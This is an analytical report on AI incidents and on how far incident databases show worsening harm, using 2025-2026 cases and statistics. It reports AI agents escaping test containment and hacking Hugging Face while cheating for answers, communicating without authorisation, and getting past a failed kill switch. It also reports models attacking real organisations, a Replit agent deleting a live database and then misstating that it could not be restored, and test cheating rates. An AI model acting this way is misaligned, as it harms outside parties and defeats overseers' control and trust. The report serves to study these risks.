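In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The hackers got into a small number of the targets. Claude also made mistakes that slowed them down, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic had an unusually good view of the campaign because the hackers were using its product. But outsiders can't easily check the percentages, and the company did not publish a figure for the damage.

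The October 2026 security emergency in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, did less harm than many people feared. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that researchers found two critical flaws in PHP during audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and that the project published repairs on 21 October. Word of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the repairs came out, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass exploitation. The known harm was therefore mostly disruption and hurried work. AI helped create the emergency, but the flaws already existed, and a criminal might have found them first.

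Late that month, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element was that the victim had an AI tool to hijack, and that the other steps needed no AI.

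Precedent supports Segal's view. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, apparently without any help from AI. But the $6.3 billion theft might have failed if Binance's tool had been harder to hijack, so it would be equally misleading to attribute all or none of the loss to AI. The loss will also be hard to reverse, because no bank can cancel a cryptocurrency transfer and investigators have to find and freeze the coins.

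### Mistakes in ordinary use

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database after its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to pause changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent's replies wrongly stated that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin restored it, so the harm was limited to lost time and a fright. Replit then separated its customers' test databases from their live ones, a precaution software engineers had recommended for decades.

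An AI error can hurt people badly when others act on it too quickly. In 2025 a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. He was not physically injured, and the police could release him, but the encounter could easily have ended worse. Jiao and colleagues regard the software's error as ordinary and blame the severity on the procedure, which sent armed officers before a person had confirmed the alert.

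### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known events of 2026 took place inside AI laboratories, during testing or training. Press coverage can make them look more numerous than they were. For example, four separate accounts describe the same break-in. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation.

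The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers news reports of AI incidents. At least two of its records include the same break-in at Hugging Face. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) covers only the break-in, while OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines it with separate events at Anthropic and Meta. Using the number of records as the number of incidents would therefore count the break-in twice and miss some of the other events.

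OpenAI had been testing how well several models could attack software. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and had tried to isolate them from the internet. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found an unapproved way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test. Muncaster reports in Infosecurity Magazine that METR counted 1,206 agents that sent over 70,000 messages, and more than 700 that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

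The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset and used four accounts on other online services. OpenAI says that its own customers' data was unaffected. The shorter OECD record, a summary written by AI, mentions that no customer data was stolen but omits the private data that the agents took. Engineers can rebuild servers and replace credentials, but they can't be sure that nobody copied the data while it was briefly public.

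OpenAI traces the behaviour to four patterns: cheating for a higher score, persisting at tasks that seem impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. Of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898 in the test) that OpenAI's models had never solved. Many agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test. The attack didn't improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from transferring private data.

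*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that people at OpenAI also missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. In late May, one internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the messages, and testing resumed. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, about seven weeks after the team first noticed the behavior.

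### Other laboratory incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found three separate incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its models had been told to break into imaginary companies in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, the simulation was in fact online, and the models attacked real organisations:

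- **A company that shared its name with an imaginary target** lost credentials and had a database exposed, including several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued even after its written reasoning had identified the target as real.
- **A security firm** lost credentials after Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site for programmers. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to the firm. The model's reasoning had raised the possibility that this was the real internet but then wrongly dismissed it.
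- **A third company** had an online application compromised after a research model scanned about 9,000 targets. This model stopped once its reasoning had identified the target as real.

The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported a separate incident from its own tests of Mythos 5.

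OpenAI's next containment failure came on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), a model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't get online, and that monitoring would catch it if it did. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed. No harm to anyone outside the company has come to light, so this was a near miss that could have caused serious harm.

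OpenAI disclosed the September escape in the same week as several older episodes, which are easy to confuse with it. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that in some of these, agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. Others involved American government sites during the summer. Condon (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without instructions to do so. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The Commission said that no nonpublic information had been accessed, and the Department found no sign of impact.

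Mills also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken problematic steps. Most had caused no known harm outside the laboratory. The episodes include failed attempts, and some come from tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The companies also run a huge number of tests, and a model that misbehaved in 5% of 400,000 runs would alone produce 20,000 episodes. The number is a reason to worry about how reliably developers control their models, but it doesn't measure how much harm AI has done.

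### A warning, or faults found and fixed?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". It expects that many other models, including open ones that anyone can download, will soon be as capable, and that some people will use them to attack others on purpose. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten grants the facts that people cite to play the incident down: OpenAI had switched off some guardrails, it may have set up the test badly, and AI systems have cheated on tests for years. But he thinks anyone who concludes that it wasn't a misaligned AI going rogue is missing the point.

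Others see faults that engineers can repair. Some people at OpenAI told Mills that the incident was a one-off, caused by unusual tests of an unreleased model. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, objects to the talk of rogue AI because people designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running. The most useful evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's later tests. When the company gave a model the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. By late October, the company had said it would no longer let frontier models go online during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

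Anthropic was cautiously optimistic in July because it judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and because its newest model had stopped unprompted. It also warned against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases, and its later tests justified that warning. In a simulated replay of the malicious-software incident, two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but Anthropic still found the rates concerning. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the result may not carry over to real attacks.

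The repairs are real, and a hundredfold improvement is large, but it can still leave many attacks. Suppose an agent without safeguards attacks an outsider once in 10,000 runs, and the improvement reduces this to once in a million. A company that carries out 50 million runs would still have about 50 attacks, and people who download an open model can remove its safeguards altogether. The September escape happened two months after OpenAI began tightening its controls, which is evidence that the company hadn't found all the faults. It isn't evidence that the damage is getting worse, since the Hugging Face case remains the most severe OpenAI has identified. The optimistic reading is right about the faults engineers know of, but the pessimistic reading is concerned with how capable models will be by the time someone finds the rest.

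### Realised harm and plausible worst harm

The World Internet Conference assesses the evidence and severity of frontier AI risks in five areas, and finds the strongest evidence of actual harm in crime, false information and critical systems. The cases above support its judgement on crime, but they give less support to its finding of substantial harm from false information. Its example there is the Irish video, which a platform removed and which did not stop Connolly from winning.

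The Conference rates current harm from long-term social effects as limited. One of its examples is an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students. Those who had practised with an AI tutor that could give them answers scored about 17% lower in the exam than students who had used no AI. The Conference also cites newer figures from the Bank of Korea, according to which young South Koreans held 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than in June 2022. It includes emotional dependence on chatbots in the same area, and if the families are right, that has already led to deaths, though "limited" may be fair for the area as a whole.

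Its severity ratings sometimes combine harm that has happened with harm that might, as when it describes both "increasing harm" and "potentially significant impacts" for critical systems. The table lists actual and possible harm separately. The worst cases in the table are plausible outcomes, not forecasts, and it lists the deaths as alleged because the lawsuits described above did not establish what caused them.

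| Risk area | Realised harm in the cases above | Plausible worst harm | World Internet Conference on evidence and severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | $25 million lost to a fake video call; espionage against about thirty organisations, successful in a few; $6.3 billion stolen from Binance, with AI's share unclear | Automated theft from millions of people, or permanent destruction of data at many organisations | Strong evidence of fraud and cyberattacks; substantial actual harm |
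| False information | A false report of a candidate's withdrawal, later removed | A fake that decides a close election or sets off violence | False content still spreading and hard to detect; substantial actual harm |
| Critical systems | A student handcuffed; a deleted database, later restored | Failure of one AI supplier disrupts many banks or hospitals at once | More high-risk uses; increasing harm |
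| Long-term social effects | Lower exam scores in one experiment; fewer jobs for the young, with AI's share unknown; deaths that families attribute to chatbots | Many young people miss the chance to acquire skills and start careers; many deaths among vulnerable users | Effects still emerging; limited current harm that accumulates |
| Catastrophe | No catastrophe; laboratory agents took credentials and limited private data from several organisations | An engineered pandemic, or permanent loss of control over AI | Evidence mainly from tests and expert judgement; actual harms emerging, potentially severe |

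## Do incident records show that AI harms are getting worse?

Public records of AI incidents are growing quickly, and people often cite them as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or contributed to it. The largest collection is the OECD's *AIM*, which monitors news reports and also includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident. According to the World Internet Conference, it has about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The pace has since increased to about 25 new records a day. The running total on the *AIM* web page was about 17,991 when the OECD listed its entries for 29 September and about 19,660 in early December.

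Stanford University's annual AI Index reports far fewer incidents but a similar trend, with 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, discuss these figures under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm", but the growth rate was steady, at 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. They add that the true totals must be far higher, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and are legally required to report only the most serious cases. That is probably right, but it doesn't show whether the number of unreported incidents is growing too.

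Several statistics on AI incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. The AI Index takes its figures from it, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Booth (2026) also used the database when reporting in TIME that incidents had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the same records. These three sources therefore do not independently confirm that incidents are increasing.

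### How the databases gather their records

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles. Editors check the articles and group those about the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most of them submit an article when they happen to read one, so the yearly total depends partly on how much time a small group of people has to read the news.

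The OECD's automated monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, more than a third of its 14,530 records were hazards, which is one reason its totals are so much larger. The entries for early December 2026 include warnings about AI from the head of MI6 and from Bill Gates, as well as Tesla's plans for driverless cars. A fall in the price of Bitcoin, which reports attributed to fears that AI would break its encryption, appears twice. In September the monitor recorded a hazard after a facial recognition trial at London railway stations that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests.

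The monitor also processes articles in a moving four-day window, so it may treat later coverage of an event as a separate event. For example, the Hugging Face break-in led to another record on 29 September, when OpenAI faced a lawsuit over it, and one more on 4 December, about the European Commission's plans to investigate such escapes.

Duplicates and warnings distort the trend if their share of the records changes, and that share probably rose in 2026, when public alarm gave journalists many more warnings to report. The World Internet Conference cautions in a footnote that growth in records is not growth in actual incidents, although its own severity ratings cite rapidly rising incident numbers. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is only mildly reassuring, because the share would also fall if incidents doubled while AI news tripled. The OECD's *Trends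 in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which can likewise fall even as the theme's incidents increase.

Both databases also miss most incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident has to pass. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it, and tell a person who will publish it. The report must then reach the database and fit its definition of an incident. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American customer passes easily, but a lending program that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably never will.

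Small changes in the share of incidents that pass each filter can greatly change the number recorded, because the pass rates multiply. If half of incidents pass each of the six filters, about 1.6% reach the database. If 60% pass each one, because victims and journalists have learned what to look for, about 4.7% do. The number of records triples with no increase in harm.

### Why a count can double while a system becomes safer

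The number of recorded incidents is roughly the product of three things:

*recorded incidents ≈ exposure × incidents per exposure × share reported*

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Consider a hypothetical delivery robot that sometimes knocks people over. In its first year it makes 10 million trips and appears in 20 incident records. The table gives three versions of its second year, each with 40 records.

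| | Trips | Accidents per million trips | Accidents | Share reported | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 10 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Second year, more trips | 40 million | 5 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Second year, more reporting | 10 million | 5 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Second year, more dangerous robot | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 20% | 40 |

Recorded injuries from a robot could rise because it makes more trips, because people report more of the injuries, or because the robot has become more dangerous. In the first case, twice as many people can get hurt even though each trip is safer. In the second, the robot is safer and fewer people get hurt. The records alone don't show which explanation is true. They also don't show severity unless somebody rates it, since a bruise and a death each count once.

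Driverless cars are a real example. American companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and Mengesha and colleagues found that the number rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Most involved property damage rather than injury. They estimate that the cars' total mileage rose from about 57 million to about 187 million over the same period, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The 2025 mileage is a rough figure, scaled up from numbers published by Waymo, the largest operator. If Waymo's share of the industry is at the high end of the estimates, the total mileage is lower, but the crash rate still falls to about 7.5. Some of these journeys replaced trips by human drivers, who also crash, so the extra 484 crashes are not all additional harm.

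The same calculation can't be done reliably for AI as a whole, because nobody has a good measure of the world's total exposure to AI. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled during 2024 and nearly tripled during 2025, while the AI Index's count of incidents grew by only about 55% a year. If the share of incidents reported had stayed the same, incidents per user would have fallen. But that share probably changed, and many of the recorded incidents have nothing to do with chatbots.

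### News reports compared with official records

Companies must file crash reports, but for most AI harms there are only news stories. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well those stories can substitute for official records. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days. The paper compares these reports with the vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state had as many as 22 collisions.

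The two series hardly moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no linear relationship. News often lags behind events, but shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to only 0.199, with news two months behind. That correlation could easily have arisen by chance.

They then used each set of records to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated". The two classifications matched for 15.3% of the months, compared with about 9.7% expected by chance. Kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible, was (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7), or 0.062. Perfect agreement would be 1.

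News coverage sometimes increased even though incidents had become rarer. Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions then fell almost to zero, but the database's monthly figures rose because the story attracted so much coverage.

Part of the mismatch comes from comparing different things, because the database also includes incidents outside California and Tesla crashes in which a person was supervising the car. Still, anyone who used the database to judge how safe California's driverless cars were would have had the same problem. Sean McGregor, who founded the database, co-wrote both this study and the one by Mengesha and colleagues, so the criticism comes from people who want the project to succeed.

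Abraham and colleagues think experts can still learn a lot by reading the reports instead of counting them. They identified Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023 as turning points in the amount of autonomous driving, and hence in the risk. They already knew the industry's history, so this is a weak test of their claim. But their approach suits the records, which are useful for explaining how a particular harm came about.

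### Are the incidents becoming more severe?

Even if incident counts are unreliable, the incidents themselves might be getting more severe. Abraham and colleagues tested this on 75 vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025. They weighted each incident 1 if it was negligible, 3 if minor, 10 if substantial and 50 if severe, then added up the weights for each month. The unweighted count showed no trend, but the weighted total rose slightly, with a p-value of 0.078. If there were no trend, chance would produce one at least this strong about 8% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%.

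The details further weaken the result. Of the 75 incidents, 72 (96%) were negligible or minor, none was severe, and the three substantial ones made up a sixth of the total weight. Only one of the three, Cruise's accident with the pedestrian, was a driverless car crash. The others were a navigation app that directed drivers towards wildfires and a dispute over how Tesla described its software.

The ratings were also designed to measure national security impact rather than injury, so neither the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 nor the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian counted as severe. Both happened in the first half of the period, so giving them the top weight would probably cancel the upward trend. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the problems with the ratings and suggest using an established crash severity scale in future.

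The MIT tracker covers many more kinds of incident and rates each for ten types of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed its 1,498 records as of June 2026. Malicious use was the largest category, with 567. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents scored 1 and only ten scored 5, the top rating. When the worst cases are this rare, a few more or fewer in a year can look like a trend. Giudici and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as quantities, since the step from 1 to 2 may be much smaller than the step from 4 to 5. A rise in average severity from 1.4 to 1.5 is therefore hard to interpret, and could just mean that journalists had stopped reporting minor cases.

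### Deepfakes

The clearest sign of worsening harm in these studies concerns deepfakes, or realistic fake images, video and audio. Abraham and colleagues found 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. No official body counts how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing software. They measured popularity by the stars users gave the programs, and counted older stars for less. They also adjusted for public attention, using Google searches for "deepfake".

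The raw count surged in 2023, but the adjusted figure had already jumped in March 2022. The jump remained when the researchers changed technical settings, such as how quickly old stars lose their value. After the jump, the adjusted figure stayed high but almost flat for the remaining 43 months, so the harm became more common relative to the popularity of the programs but did not keep increasing.

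GitHub stars are a weak measure of exposure because they reflect interest among programmers. The pupils in Almendralejo used a commercial app, which people can use without visiting GitHub. If use of such apps grew faster than star counts, exposure grew more than the researchers assumed, and some of the apparent rise in risk was a rise in use. Abraham and colleagues accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per exposure. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, but the number of victims has grown in either case.

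They also describe how easily such findings become exaggerated as people repeat them. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found deepfake fraud happening on an industrial scale.

### Four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues classify harms using the distinction between exposure and risk. They estimate total harm and exposure for two successive periods, then calculate the harm per exposure in each. They assign the harm to one of four trajectories based on the direction of each trend.

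| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Act urgently and look for the causes |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep monitoring, in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still affected |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the present approach |

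A harm is unclassifiable if either trend can't be established. Driverless car crashes are classed as mitigating even though the total number of crashes nearly doubled, so the label does not necessarily mean fewer incidents. The trajectories also leave out the size of the harm, and a government might reasonably prioritize a large harm that is mitigating over a tiny one that is escalating.

### Chatbots and self-harm

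In their main case study, the researchers examine how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when American users seek support. A search of the OECD monitor produced eight matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

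Since most such conversations are private, they estimated the numbers from other data, much of it from OpenAI:

- **Users.** ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, about 18% of them in the United States. Allowing for ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic, the number of Americans using any chatbot in a given week rose from about 34 million to about 243 million.
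- **Conversations about suicide.** OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to every chatbot and to both years.
- **Bad responses.** From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they inferred that ChatGPT responded badly in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. They applied these figures to every chatbot too.

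On these assumptions, there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number with bad responses rose from about 2.4 million to about 4 million. Harm per exposure therefore fell from 60% to 33%, while total harm grew by about two thirds. Mengesha and colleagues classify the case as mitigating.

The weekly numbers changed more than the yearly totals show. Under the same assumptions, the estimated number of bad conversations rose from about 31,000 a week in January 2024 to roughly 150,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 in December 2025. The weekly total ended slightly lower than it started, although seven times as many people were using chatbots by then. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

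How believable this is depends almost entirely on the third assumption. The estimates of harm and exposure start from the same number of conversations, so errors in that number cancel out when harm is divided by exposure. That leaves OpenAI's results on its own tests, which are extended to its competitors. OpenAI chose challenging conversations for those tests, so the failure rate in ordinary use may have been lower. It published some results only as charts or relative improvements, and none for models before GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Its safeguards have also tended to weaken in long conversations, like those before several of the known deaths.

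Harm can also increase in one group even when the average doesn't. Most of the well-known cases involve teenagers, and many teenagers use services such as Character.AI, whose personas tend to agree with users. Character.AI grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. If its responses didn't improve as ChatGPT's did, the risk to its users could have stayed high while the national average fell.

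Mengesha and colleagues express their uncertainty with a simulation that allows the harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5, both of which are rough guesses. It gives a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, which they are not. As a result, the weights reflect doubts about user numbers that hardly affect the ratio, and may reflect too little doubt about OpenAI's tests. The study supports the modest conclusion that ChatGPT's responses probably improved a great deal in late 2025.

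### Why cyberattacks and scams are unclassifiable

Both harms that Mengesha and colleagues could classify come from products whose makers or regulators track how much they are used. Attackers don't publish how many people they have targeted, and failed attacks mostly go unreported, so we can't assume that the record on misuse is improving as it is for driverless cars and chatbots.

For cyberattacks, the researchers asked how many large financial firms suffer data breaches after attacks that use AI. In a yearly survey by the telecoms company Verizon, recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 one year to 50 the next, while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects which organisations supplied data that year, because Verizon's contributors change and most of the records don't give the firm's size. No source separates attacks that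 used AI from those that didn't, and nobody knows how many attacks failed. The researchers think that AI-assisted attacks are becoming more common, but they can't tell whether each attack is more likely to succeed.

Investment scams that use deepfakes leave more evidence. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to about 73,000 in 2025, and total losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. Total losses grew because there were more complaints; the average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to about $118,000. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, though the number that involved it is probably much higher. There is no comparable figure for 2024 because the FBI's report did not yet have a section on AI.

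Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of people who lose money to mass-market fraud report it to a public body or consumer organisation. If that share rose to 7%, complaints would increase by 40% even if the number of victims stayed the same. The number of attempted scams is even harder to estimate. Security companies report enormous increases in deepfake attacks, but they measure different things, such as attempts to fool call centres. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses, perhaps because people are learning to recognise the fakes, but they don't classify the trend because this is only a guess.

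## What evidence would show that severity is rising?

Counting incidents cannot show whether AI harms are getting more severe. That requires measuring severity directly and deciding in advance what each result would mean. Otherwise both camps can explain any outcome afterwards. Those who consider AI a normal technology can call a disaster an ordinary accident of a young technology, and those who consider its risks urgent can say after a quiet year that the danger has not arrived yet.

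The table lists seven possible indicators. Its figures on cheating and on biological weapons come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Nobody has set official thresholds, so those in the last two columns are proposals, and a government might reasonably choose others.

| Indicator | Present reading | Sign of rising severity | Result that would support the normal technology view |
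|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure | Falling for driverless cars and probably for ChatGPT; unknown for scams and cyberattacks | Deaths or losses per million uses rise for several years | They keep falling as use grows, in scams and cyberattacks as well |
| Largest losses | $6.3 billion at Binance, with AI's share unclear; $25 million at Arup, where AI was essential | A growing share of incidents costs over $100 million | The share stays flat or falls |
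| Time to contain and recover | About seven weeks from OpenAI's first warning sign until it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in | Victims take longer to notice or repair harm, or lose more before they do | Detection takes hours, and victims recover fully |
| Serious near misses | OpenAI's September escape, in which a kill switch failed; no shared register | More events per million test runs get past all but the last safeguard | Fewer do, even though companies search harder |
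| Harm without human direction | Agents took credentials and limited private data from several organisations | An agent causes deaths or large losses that nobody told it to cause | Harm stays small while agents become far more common |
| Dangerous capability in independent tests | Agents complete some week-long programming tasks; single attempts to get help with biological weapons broke two new models' safeguards 2.9% and 6.2% of the time | Novices with AI succeed at dangerous tasks that they fail at without it | AI gives novices little extra help, or safeguards reliably block it |
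| Rule-breaking in tests | Agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model | Newer models cheat more often, or do more damage when they cheat | Rates fall at every developer, and so do incidents in real use |

Most of these indicators could change without AI harms becoming more severe. Reported near misses will increase if companies search their records more thoroughly, and a loss larger than any before it may only mean that more people are using AI. The evidence would be much more convincing if several indicators moved together, especially if harm per exposure rose in an area with good data on use.

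### When a few events do most of the damage

Average severity is a poor guide when one event can cost as much as thousands of others. The average loss in the FBI's roughly 73,000 complaints about investment fraud in 2025 was about $118,000, down from the previous year. A single theft the size of Binance's would have raised that average to about $205,000, making severity seem to rise even though the other victims had lost exactly the same amount.

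The largest loss is also misleading unless we account for the number of incidents. Suppose AI losses follow a pattern like that of earthquakes, where large events are rarer than small ones in a fairly regular proportion. If incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, then among 1,000 incidents that cost at least $10,000, about 100 will cost at least $100,000, ten at least $1 million and one at least $10 million. The ten largest will typically account for about 40% of the total losses.

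If people use AI more and the number of incidents grows to 10,000, we would expect one of them to cost at least $100 million. That record would be ten times higher than the previous one, even though any given incident is no more likely to be large than before. A government still has to prepare for the larger loss, but the loss doesn't show that AI has become more dangerous to use.

A better test is whether the share of incidents above a fixed threshold is growing. If about ten in every 1,000 incidents have cost over $1 million, a year with 20 in 1,000 would be strong evidence of a change, because chance alone would produce at least that many only about once in 300 years. A year with 14 would be weak evidence, since chance would produce at least that many about once in seven years. Nobody yet has enough reliable records of AI losses to run this test, or to know whether the losses follow the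 earthquake pattern.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* similarly rates 3,607 complaints about AI agents that users posted online. It classes 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 1,468 (40.7%) as involving no real damage. The project also publishes the monthly breakdown since January 2025, so readers can see whether the severe share is growing. But nobody has verified the reports, an AI model assigns the ratings, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a misnamed file. The severe share could also rise because people gave agents access to more important files, even if agents made mistakes no more often.

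### What four quiet years can show

AI has caused no catastrophe in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. A catastrophe here means more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, the definition used in a recent survey of experts. The absence of a catastrophe so far is reassuring, but much less so than most people would guess.

Suppose catastrophes happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance of getting through four years without one is then *e*^(−4*r*). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with four quiet years at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5% and solve for *r*:

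*e*^(−4*r*) = 0.05, so *r* = 3.0 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.75

A rate of 0.75 means three catastrophes every four years on average, and about a 53% chance of at least one in any given year. Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks the risk has been that high, so the years without a catastrophe rule out almost nothing that either side believes.

The expert survey's estimate of 21.5% over five years is equivalent to about 4.7% a year, compounded, if the risk is the same each year. At that rate, four years without an event would be about 82% likely. We would need about 62 such years to reject the estimate at 95% confidence.

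We would also expect four quiet years if the true risk were one in a million, so they provide little evidence for or against the estimate.

All of this assumes a constant rate, which is probably wrong because models have become far more capable. If the risk was 1% in the first year and doubled every year, four quiet years would still be about 86% likely, but the risk would be 16% in the fifth year and 32% in the sixth. If safeguards are improving faster than capabilities, the risk could instead be falling, and an estimate based on past years would be too high. Most of the quiet record comes from systems weaker than today's, so we can't tell from it whether the risk is rising or falling.

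### Near misses and response times

Near misses can provide evidence much sooner than catastrophes because there are more of them. If one in 100 serious near misses turned into a catastrophe, five a year would mean about a 5% annual risk, close to the experts' figure. If the number rose to 15 a year, officials would notice within a year or two, but they might need decades to notice the same change by counting catastrophes.

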